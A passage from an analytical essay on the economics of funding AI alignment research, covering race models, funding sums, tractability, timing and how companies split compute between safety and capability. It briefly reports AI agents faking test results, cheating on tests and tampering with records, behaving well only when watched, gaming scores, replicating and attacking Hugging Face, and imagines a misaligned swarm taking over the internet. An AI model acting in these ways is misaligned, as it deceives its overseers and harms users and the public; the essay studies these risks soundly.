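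Suppose a method for detecting hidden aims in a model would cost $50 million to develop and would be worth $30 million to each of five AI companies. The method would be worth $150 million to them together, but no company would pay for it alone. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can easily be excluded. Published alignment findings fit that definition well. All five companies would benefit if they shared the cost, but each would benefit more if the other four paid for it.

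If one of five companies developed an alignment method and kept it secret, the other four would go on building models without it, and a disaster at any of them could hurt the first company too.

The harm from a failure also falls mostly on outsiders. If a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage and the company responsible is worth $1 trillion, its owners can lose only a tenth of the total. Research that cuts the chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 billion to the world and $1 billion to them. Extinction is a partial exception, because shareholders would die with everyone else. But a small shareholder who wants a safer company has little influence over it and gains just as much if other shareholders push for safety instead, so the public-good problem recurs among shareholders.

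### Why rivals punish delay

Safety work can also make a company lose its lead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of this in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each company has a capability *c*, which measures how fast it could build transformative AI if it took no precautions. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The company with the highest score builds transformative AI first, and a disaster leaves every company with nothing.

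In the simplest case, the companies know each other's capabilities and losing is worth nothing, so the runner-up has no reason not to drop its safety to zero. To be sure of winning, the leader must keep its safety level no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third with two companies and a sixth with five, so the average risk is 67% with two and 83% with five. If losing matters less to the companies, the runner-up has less reason to cut safety, and the leader can be more careful.

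These percentages are not forecasts, since the model assumes that an AI built without any precautions is certain to cause a disaster. But a small change to the model shows what outside funding might do. Suppose free, published research halves how much safety reduces the score, which becomes *c* − *s*/2. With the same lead, the leader can then add twice as much safety without falling behind.

| Number of companies | Risk with safety at full cost | Risk with safety at half cost |
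|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |

With five companies in the race, halving how much safety work slows each one down does about as much good as removing three of them, and it doesn't require anyone to slow down out of goodwill. But it achieves nothing if the companies are tied, because any safety work would still put a company behind.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same pool of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed and the danger rises. If the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect the outcome to be worse for them than if nobody built the technology.

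Some invented numbers show how this can be rational. Say the prize is worth $100 billion, a catastrophe would cost each company $1 trillion, and a rival working alone has a 15% chance of causing one. A company that stays out expects to lose $150 billion. If it joins, the competition raises the chance of catastrophe to 17%, which brings the expected loss from catastrophe to $170 billion. But the company also gets an even chance at the prize, worth $41.5 billion after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. Its overall expected loss is $128.5 billion, so it joins. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda likewise reasons that the catastrophe would hit the company anyway, so it may as well try to win.

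*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that in a race where the winner takes most of the gains, players will deploy as if the risk weren't there, however large the catastrophe. The example above doesn't support a claim that strong. If the catastrophe cost $3 trillion, the two extra percentage points of risk would have an expected cost of $60 billion, more than the chance at the prize is worth, and the company would stay out. Fear of disaster can restrain a company that believes its own entry makes things worse, but most companies seem to believe their entry makes things better.

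There is some evidence that people behave as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A laboratory game is very different from a real company's decisions, but the result suggests that the company in second place is the most likely to cut its alignment budget.

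*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much rivalry matters. In its model, three labs race from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months when racing, but would take 69 under a common rule that set the best pace for all three jointly. Competition for the prize explains 65% of the extra risk of catastrophe in the main scenario and 44% in a milder one, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation. The rest arises because each lab bears only part of the danger it creates.

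The precision is a little misleading. The 18-month figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the labs choose to race at the assumed speed. The calculation therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but it doesn't show that competition is that strong.

Gan's results are also discouraging for anyone who hopes that money will be enough. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while slowing to the common pace cuts it to 4.1%. The reason is that Gan assumes steeply diminishing returns: five times as much computing power makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. Nobody has measured those returns, and the model has no place for a new idea from outside the labs. (Whether labs should have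 to reserve a minimum share for safety is a separate question.)

If one company slows down by itself, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its rivals to slow down too, provided they believe its commitment. Gan finds that rivals slow down only partly. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, and Gan predicts that it won't slow the race.

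*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can also lead a company to hold back, so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments without paying for them. A first-mover advantage encourages early release instead, especially when companies use similar technology. The leading AI companies build similar systems and behave as though being first matters a great deal, so early release looks like the greater danger at present.

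### What customers will pay for

The best reply to all this is the commercial argument behind Shah's optimism, that misaligned products sell badly. Few customers will keep paying for an agent that deletes files, fakes its test results or lets malicious websites hijack it. AI companies will therefore pay for research on these problems without help from donors, and a donor who funds it may only free up the company's money for something else.

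Giving every company more resources could make things worse. In the model that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use, it always brings the technology sooner, but it makes the technology safer only when there are few competitors, and more dangerous when there are many.

Companies have much less commercial reason to study faults that customers never see. A model that behaves well only when someone is watching will sell about as well as one that always behaves well, at least until something goes badly wrong. Customers also don't pay to protect strangers, such as the people whom Mark's recommendation model polarised. And a theory of how to align systems far more capable than today's has no customers yet. By the time it does, rivals will have read the paper and will be able to use the theory too.

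Companies also have a reason to avoid research that might produce bad news. A convincing demonstration that current training methods can't give a powerful system reliable goals would be extremely useful to governments but would do serious commercial harm to the company that published it. This pressure isn't overwhelming, since companies do publish embarrassing findings, as Anthropic did about Claude's break-ins. But Anthropic's findings concerned faults it could hope to fix.

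So premise 5 is weak as a claim about alignment research in general, but much stronger for basic research on future systems, methods that reveal hidden faults, and work that may end in an argument for stopping.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with each dollar, often compare causes by multiplying three ratios:

good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)

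The first ratio is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. The middle terms cancel, so the formula is true by definition. It is useful because people can sometimes guess the three parts when they can't guess the whole.

Take a 1% risk that misaligned AI kills all 8 billion people, or 80 million expected deaths. Solving 1% of the problem then prevents 800,000 of them. Suppose that a 1% increase in resources solves 0.05% of the problem, which means that each doubling of the field solves about 3.5%. Every 1% increase then prevents 40,000 expected deaths, but it costs more and more as the field grows:

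| Money already in the field | An extra $1 million adds | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1% | 40,000 | $25 |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 4,000 | $250 |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 400 | $2,500 |

Once funding reaches $16 billion, saving a life through alignment research costs $4,000, the same as saving one with bednets in Greaves and MacAskill's comparison. Beyond that point, money saves more lives if spent on bednets, although the AI risk is still enormous.

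The answer depends heavily on the second ratio, the one people know least about. If research is 100 times less productive than the example assumes, bednets become the better buy once the field has $160 million. A government that values each life at $10 million should keep funding research long after that, because even at $1 billion, preventing one more death would cost only $25,000.

The formula also assumes smooth progress. A research programme may instead achieve nothing until it has enough people, and then achieve a lot at once. The first few million dollars would then be the worst value rather than the best. A percentage of "the field" also means little if most of the money goes to work irrelevant to the risk in question.

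### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, has awarded $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit that works on the theory of alignment and tests it with experiments. That is more than five times what the field's one major foundation was spending per year in 2021. Of the $160 million, $108 million is firm, and the rest depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving has also made a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, which supplied one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

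Public money comes in smaller amounts. The Alignment Project, a British-led fund whose grants went to LawZero and others, started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and now has £27 million (about $36 million). UK AISI reports that its backers include Canadian and Australian government bodies, charities, and the companies Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million.

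The companies' own spending is harder to measure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing power in the week of 13–20 July 2026. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes publishing such figures regularly. Anthropic also said that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), so the percentage understates the effort. An interpretability researcher, for example, may spend a month thinking about a result that took an afternoon to compute. The estimate also covers only one week at one company.

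Even so, 6% of a very large budget is a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If research and development took half of that, which is only a guess, safety's 6% would be worth $1.2 billion a year, more than seven times the entire Resolution grant. Some of it will have gone to safeguards for current products. But the field is no longer a few underpaid enthusiasts, and AI companies quite possibly already pay for most of the world's safety research.

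Critics think the field has plenty of money. Fortune (2025) reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of technology, had traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors connected with effective altruism. Weiss-Blatt has since put the total at nearly $3 billion. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used the earlier count to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. That count covers efforts "to study or mitigate" existential risk, and Weiss-Blatt's map of the field includes think tanks and groups that campaign for strict regulation or a moratorium. The whole sum is relevant to how much political influence these donors have bought, but the amount spent on alignment research must be a good deal less. Even if all $3 billion had gone to research, it would cover less than a month of Anthropic's computing bill at the current rate.

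Anthropic's computing bill doesn't show which good projects still lack money, although people raising money for alignment often make comparisons like that one. The bill matters indirectly because it has grown roughly ninetyfold from $433 million in 2023. That growth suggests that dangerous systems may arrive sooner, which would leave less time for slow research to produce results.

Alignment research is much less neglected than it was five years ago, but it is probably still underfunded for the size of the problem if the risk is anywhere near 1% and the research works tolerably well. On the figures in the example above, a field with a few billion dollars in funding would still prevent deaths for under $1,000 each. Theory and other basic research are more neglected than total spending suggests, because companies account for so much of it.

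This could change quickly. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If even 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would gain $2 billion a year. Nobody has promised the money. But if it arrives, a dollar given now will have done more than a dollar given afterwards, so donors who already accept the argument have a reason to hurry.

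### Whether money is what the field lacks

More money helps only if there are good researchers to fund. The Alignment Project's applicants came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so there doesn't seem to be a shortage of people. Reviewers rejected most of them early, but 41 proposals were shortlisted and not funded. OpenAI says grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, so funding all 41 would have cost at most about £41 million, which is what Anthropic spends on computing in twelve hours. Some of the 41 presumably deserved to be rejected, but it would be surprising if none were worth funding.

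Experienced people are scarcer. Resolution's founders say a shortage of senior researchers who could help start new organisations is one thing holding funders back, and they admit their own hiring may make it worse. Several of the founders came from the British institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project. Resolution hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, so the firm part of its grant comes to $1.4 million to $2.7 million per planned job, including computing power. Some of that will pay for work these people would have done elsewhere. The gain is whatever they can do together, with more computing power, that they couldn't do before.

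Funding can also increase the number of researchers, though slowly. It pays for doctoral students and for salaries high enough to compete with the companies. Resolution promises to pay well above what universities and charities offer, but it can't match the shares that a leading AI company gives its staff.

AI may loosen this limit faster than training people does. In April 2026 Anthropic set nine copies of Claude to work on an open-ended safety research problem, leaving them to propose hypotheses, run experiments and share their findings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the copies closed 97% of the performance gap on the task in 800 hours of combined work, while two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. The computing cost about $18,000, or about $22 per hour of Claude's work.

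If results like this were typical, a donor could buy almost unlimited alignment research. They probably aren't typical yet, because the agents had a score to raise, and much alignment research consists of working out what to measure. The OpenAI agents in the ExploitGym tests also showed what can happen when agents are judged only by a score. Resolution is betting heavily on automation anyway, partly because a proof is easier to check than a promising experiment, but its founders expect the AI systems to make some mistakes that are very hard to catch.

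Outsiders can buy computing power, but they can't easily buy access to the newest models. The leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to a separate estimate from Epoch AI. But companies may keep their newest models internal for months, and may refuse to share them with a small group that can't protect them from theft. Resolution gives this as one reason for being large, since one big organisation can pay for good security once.

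### Whether alignment is possible at all

If the second ratio in the formula is zero, the product is also zero, and the case for funding fails however large the stakes are. Some people think the ratio is zero or close to it.

One argument comes from the theory of computation. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. "Never harms its users" looks like such a property, so no test can sort all possible AI systems into safe and unsafe.

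The theorem rules out a single test that works on every program, but it doesn't show that alignment is impossible, because people only need to check the AIs they build. Engineers routinely avoid the theorem's limit by writing programs they know how to check, and they have proved useful facts about aircraft software and operating systems this way.

Großmann's point about the difficulty of checking neural networks is closer to right, because developers don't design networks to be easy to check. Worst cases may be rare in practice, but that is little comfort if a system is far more capable than its testers and has some reason to find them. Still, premise 4 requires only that research lower the risk, not that it guarantee safety.

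It is harder to say how far such research can get before it is needed. Developers have done fairly well at reducing faults they could observe. For example, newer Claude models took harmful actions less often in the simulated replication. Developers have made much less progress on the problem Resolution aims to solve, which is how to have good reason to trust a superintelligent system before training it.

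Resolution's approach shows what progress might look like and how far away it is. One proposed method, called debate, has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. Theorists would like to prove that with enough training and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour under such a scheme falls to a tolerable level. They have similar proofs for some simpler learning algorithms, but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to produce one for neural networks either. It hopes to prove results under simplifying assumptions and then change real training to come closer to meeting them. Much could go wrong. For example, honesty might be the best strategy in a debate, but training might never find it. The founders say that every one of their lines of research could fail.

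Alignment research can be worth a donor's money even if it will probably fail. In the earlier example, where the field already has $1 billion, preventing a death costs $250. If the research has only a 10% chance of working as well as assumed, and otherwise achieves nothing, the expected cost per death prevented rises to $2,500, which is still lower than for bednets. A donor would have to be confident that alignment is hopeless to reject the case for funding on these grounds, and the impossibility arguments don't justify that much confidence.

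If nobody can align a superintelligence, the most useful thing alignment researchers could do is show this convincingly before someone builds one. Resolution is looking for evidence of why alignment is hard, among other results. But that evidence would have to persuade the companies or their governments, and the race models give some reason to doubt that the companies would stop on their own.

### Why funders look outside the companies

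OpenAI has its own alignment team, but it also donated to the Alignment Project, which pays outsiders to do alignment research. OpenAI says developers are best placed to do work that requires frontier models and a lot of computing power, but that in many other kinds of research "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". The company also wants some research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop working as models improve. A company under pressure to release its next model has trouble protecting such work.

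Resolution's founders think most safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to a few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that people who join a company to try something else get drawn into urgent work on the next model. If all the companies rely on similar methods, one unexpected flaw could undermine them all. A theoretical approach with a lower chance of success can then be worth more than another competent experiment, because it is less likely to fail for the same reason as the others.

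Outsiders are also freer to deliver bad news. Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because they might find only obstacles and want to say so loudly. That reason will appeal to anyone who thinks Karpf has a point about evaluators who hope for a job at the company they evaluate.

But independence from the companies is hard to maintain when so much of the money comes from AI. OpenAI says its gift doesn't influence which projects the Alignment Project chooses, and a fund with many backers and outside reviewers is reasonably well protected. Philanthropy is more exposed. Stan warns that if the next wave of donations comes from people who got rich on Anthropic and OpenAI shares, independent scrutiny of those companies will depend on their stock-market value. A crash would cut the researchers' budgets along with the companies', and a finding that hurt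 the companies' value could shrink the donations that paid for it. Government grants don't have that problem, but the Alignment Project's entire fund is less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving has awarded to Resolution.

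## How to divide effort between alignment and capability research

Premise 6 is that capability research should not have first claim on money, researchers and computing power. It still has a serious claim, because more capable AI may produce treatments for people who would otherwise die waiting, and may help with other dangers such as pandemics. But time and resources spent on alignment may prevent a disaster that would kill those patients along with everyone else. Dividing the effort means weighing the lives saved by faster progress against those saved by safer progress, and nobody knows either number.

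### The order in which technologies arrive

The world is safer if people learn to engineer deadly viruses after they can make vaccines within days, rather than before, even if both orders lead to the same technology by the same date. Bostrom based a policy on this idea and called it differential technological development. Under the definition quoted in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), people should hold back dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it.

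For AI, the policy means having alignment methods ready before anyone builds the systems that need them. New money for alignment research can help with this without slowing capability research, so people who oppose slowing AI down can support it too. Moving researchers or chips from capability to alignment has a larger effect on which arrives first, because it speeds up one and slows down the other, but it also means giving up some capability progress.

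The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that anyone worried about long-term survival should usually want faster technological progress. Suppose that today's technology carries a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, and that safer technology will end the danger in 20 years. The total risk is about 18%. If progress goes twice as fast, the danger lasts ten years and the total risk is about 10%. If progress stops, the danger never ends and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Sending the world back to 1924 might lower this year's risk, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

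Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this kind of danger "state risk" because it comes from remaining in a dangerous state. They also expect richer societies to buy more safety, because richer people gain less from an extra dollar of consumption and have more to lose by dying. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

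Transition risk comes from developing something new. If the first superhuman AI has a 10% chance of escaping control no matter when somebody builds it, hurrying only brings that risk sooner. Hurrying increases the risk if haste itself is dangerous. *Strategy* (2026) quotes a concession from the newer version that faster growth increases transition risk when the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

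Much of the danger from misalignment seems to be transition risk that rises with faster development, because a developer in a hurry has less time to test. The optimistic result also assumes that every relevant technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Their argument is a good reason not to freeze technology in general, but it doesn't justify speeding up AI capability while alignment falls behind.

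### Early work and late work

Even a donor who is sure that alignment deserves more effort has to decide when to fund it. In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord compares this to nearsightedness, because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

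Other work is more valuable when done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner prevents more wasted effort. A researcher who trains at 25 has longer to use the skill than one who trains at 50. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting people might well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to start early because each step depends on the one before, though Ord was least certain about this. He recommended spending a decade building up the field and doing most of the direct research afterward.

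When Ord wrote, the median expert in one survey gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and most of the risk seemed to be 25 to 35 years away. His decade of preparation ended in 2024. Researchers can now study agents that cheat on tests and tamper with the records, so they are much less nearsighted than Ord's imaginary researcher, and his own reasoning now favours direct research over recruitment. A donor who pays for a five-year doctorate is betting that the student will graduate in time. That bet still deserves part of the budget because, as Ord stresses in *Broad Timelines*, nobody knows when AI will start to transform the world, and a portfolio of work should reflect that uncertainty.

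### Deaths during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should wait for safer AI, counting only the interests of those already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. Critics often use Russian roulette as the comparison instead.

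In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, and at that death rate they live for another 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, it still lengthens the average life as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

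That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If alignment research makes a later launch safer, people could also wait. Bostrom assumes that before the launch, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk. On his assumptions, and with no discounting of future years, waiting one year makes sense only if that year's research lowers the risk by at least about two percentage points.

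In his results, it is usually best to launch at once if the risk is low and to wait a few years if it is higher. The best wait is longest when safety research makes slow but real progress, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and waiting achieves little if there is almost no progress.

Bostrom's simplest model makes waiting a year or two look worse than it is, because it assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 1 in 130 of the world's population. The rate is lower than Bostrom's because most people are far from old age. With the real figure, a year's wait would have to lower a 20% risk by only about half a percentage point to be worthwhile. The correction matters less in the versions where Bostrom discounts future years, because the discounting then accounts for much of the result.

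His more detailed versions separate the time before artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth) from the time after it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have such a system, because researchers can then test it and use it to help with their work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then wait some months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The length of the wait should also depend on what the tests find, so research into better tests is valuable whatever the pace.

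The plan's weak point is the pause at the end. If five companies are racing and the leader is two months ahead, it can't delay its system for a year without losing its lead. And if everyone has rushed, expecting time for safety work later, a failed pause leaves them worse off than steady progress would have.

The surgical comparison also has a moral problem. A heart patient risks only his own life, and he consents to it. Launching superintelligence would risk everyone's life without asking them, including the lives of healthy children who could have waited decades for a safer launch. Bostrom agrees that people's interests differ, since the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch. He thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls such arguments for acceleration "abhorrent" in present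 circumstances.

Bostrom also leaves out future generations. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he warned that finding the best date overall would require considering other important factors. If every possible future life counts, as in his 2003 argument, even a tiny reduction in existential risk could justify a very long delay.

People who want superintelligence as soon as it is safe enough should be especially keen to fund alignment research, because that work makes it safe enough sooner.

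### When to stop

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published the following year, approaches the same trade-off through economic growth. Suppose that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, but every year of using it carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about 6 years of consumption, because people there value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. If the risk is 1% a year, the loss from another year of AI is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. If the risk is 2% a year, the loss is 12% and people should stop at once.

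As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and they would pay more to stay alive. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, that takes 40 years. By then people are 55 times richer and have run a total risk of one in three. If satisfaction instead levels off towards a ceiling, they may reach the stopping point after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly finds that a planner for whom extra consumption quickly loses value will tolerate very little existential risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

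Jones then considers a single gamble, in which everyone either dies at once or enjoys the benefits of AI from then on. "Risk aversion" here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| What AI delivers | Largest acceptable risk, risk aversion 2 | Largest acceptable risk, risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |
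| Unlimited consumption, and half the death rate | 30.4% | 26.9% |

Unlimited wealth hardly changes how much extinction risk is acceptable, because people can only enjoy so much of it. Halving the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, greatly raises the acceptable risk because it adds years of life, which extinction would take away. The strongest case for speed therefore depends on medicine. It supports faster progress on disease, but doesn't apply to a company that spends its computing power on better advertising or video.

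Jones describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". The paper also leaves out spending on safety, and Jones concedes that it may be best to wait until such spending has reduced the risk. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include safety spending in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for the pause calculations, and the corrected version favours a pause in some cases.

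### Who should give up computing power

A funder with a fixed date in mind still has to decide how to use computing power until then. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models one AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers. At what Gan calls full speed, the company allocates 50% to capability, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Getting from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts takes 18 months, as in Gan's model of the race.

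The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At full speed, there is a 75% chance of this within those 18 months. Gan took this figure from the AI Futures Project too, and also tried 25%. Part of the risk builds up with every month that a powerful AI is in use, and part comes from each step up in capability.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that scales down all later danger. Half of this learning happens without dedicated computing power, for example when the company studies models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power given to safety research, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up total learning by only about a fifth.

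A company that gives safety research more computing power must take it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers keeps new capabilities on schedule but makes service slower or scarcer. Taking it from capability research slows progress at the frontier, so safety knowledge has longer to build up before each dangerous step, but people also live longer with each dangerous model and customers wait longer for better ones. Halving the capability share delays the endpoint by about four months rather than 18, partly because the company's stock of chips keeps growing.

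In Gan's main comparisons, customers lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

| Rule | Capability share | Safety share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 75% |
| Customers pay, safety share constant | 50% | 14.8% | 58% |
| Customers pay, safety share highest at the start | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | 51% |
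| Capability research may also pay | Slightly below 50% on average | Highest at the start | 50–51% |

Spending early works better because knowledge gained in the first month protects people in every later month. Customers also lose less early on, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to run on them. With a starting risk of 25%, the same kind of rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 14%. In both cases, the rule removes about half of the danger that would have built up at full speed.

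These percentages describe a scenario and are not predictions. Gan assumed the 75% and 25% figures, and set the effectiveness of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut a 75% risk to 40%. The falls to 51% and 14% follow from those assumptions, and no experiment has tested them. Gan also assumed that the danger ends with the 18 months. In a version of the model where the danger continues, even a rule that raises the safety share throughout leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

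Asking which activities should give up computing power for alignment research is more useful than asking about percentages, because the answer doesn't depend on the starting risk. It depends largely on whether the chips used for capability research can switch to serving customers as soon as that research is finished. If they can, customers gain a lot from an early finish, and they lose less by giving up some service now than by waiting. If they can't, customers lose little by waiting, and capability research should give up computing power too.

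Capability research should also give up some computing power if it already uses more than about 64% of the total, because losing each percentage point then slows progress less. Gan thinks this applies to Anthropic, whose accounts attribute at least 73% of its 2026 computing expenses to uses other than serving paying customers, although those uses include free users and the company's internal use. The more people are willing to sacrifice for safety, the larger the share that should come from capability research. If the limit on that sacrifice is six times as high, taking all the computing power from customers leaves a 30% risk. Taking some from capability research as well lowers the risk to 21%, or to 14.5% if its chips can't be switched to serving customers.

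In Gan's model of three companies racing each other, by contrast, slowing down did far more good than extra safety spending. But the companies in that model took 69 months instead of 18. Here no step may arrive more than 12 months late, which rules out such a long slowdown.

The case for moving effort from capability to safety also depends on safety research working. If it produces no knowledge, taking computing power from capability research only adds months of exposure to dangerous models. If it is a tenth as effective as assumed, safety spending still helps, but slowing capability research reduces the benefit. A donor who doubts that alignment research works therefore has a reason to test whether it does before asking anyone to slow capability research.

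### Fixed shares for safety

Several people have proposed simpler rules. Gan reports that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Ethical use includes matters such as fairness, so alignment could get less than a third. If the full third went to safety, Gan's imaginary company would have to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to about 18%, assuming the increase came from capability research. That target is demanding, but not extreme compared with rules that start above a third.

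OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind. In July 2023 it pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured to date for aligning superintelligence over the next four years. The pledge did not cover computing power secured later. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of what it has now will be little more than 1% of what it has in four years.

In May 2024, less than a year after the pledge, OpenAI dissolved the team that was supposed to use the computing power. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI continued alignment research in other teams, but nobody outside the company could check whether it kept the promise or force it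 to.

The AI Futures Project wants rules that governments would enforce. Its plan sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. Capability research can use only what is left, so the two minimums together limit it. The plan also restricts which models researchers may use to build new ones and limits the risk a company may run each month.

Inspectors could fairly easily check part of a rule that set a minimum share of computing power for safety research. Computing power is physical and countable, and a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is much harder to tell safety research from capability research, and a company subject to the rule would have a strong incentive to relabel capability work as safety work. According to Gan, Anthropic manages its computing power as a single pool and counted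 its safety share from best-effort labels. Some genuine safety research also makes models more capable. In Gan's tests, uncertainty about the size of this effect made it harder to choose a good rule than uncertainty about how well safety research works.

A fixed share is also a crude measure of effort. A company can meet it by running expensive experiments of little value, while a theorist who runs no experiments adds nothing to the total. The rule is better than no rule if companies would otherwise spend almost nothing on safety. If they already spend a good deal, it matters more who chooses the projects.

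### Why Amodei changed his mind

Money and chips can speed up alignment research, but some of it still takes time. Pacing means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked companies in an open letter to pause the training of their most powerful models for at least six months. Amodei writes that slowing down "made little sense back then", because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He says studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

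By September 2026 Amodei had come to the opposite view. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, with drastically faster progress since about the summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

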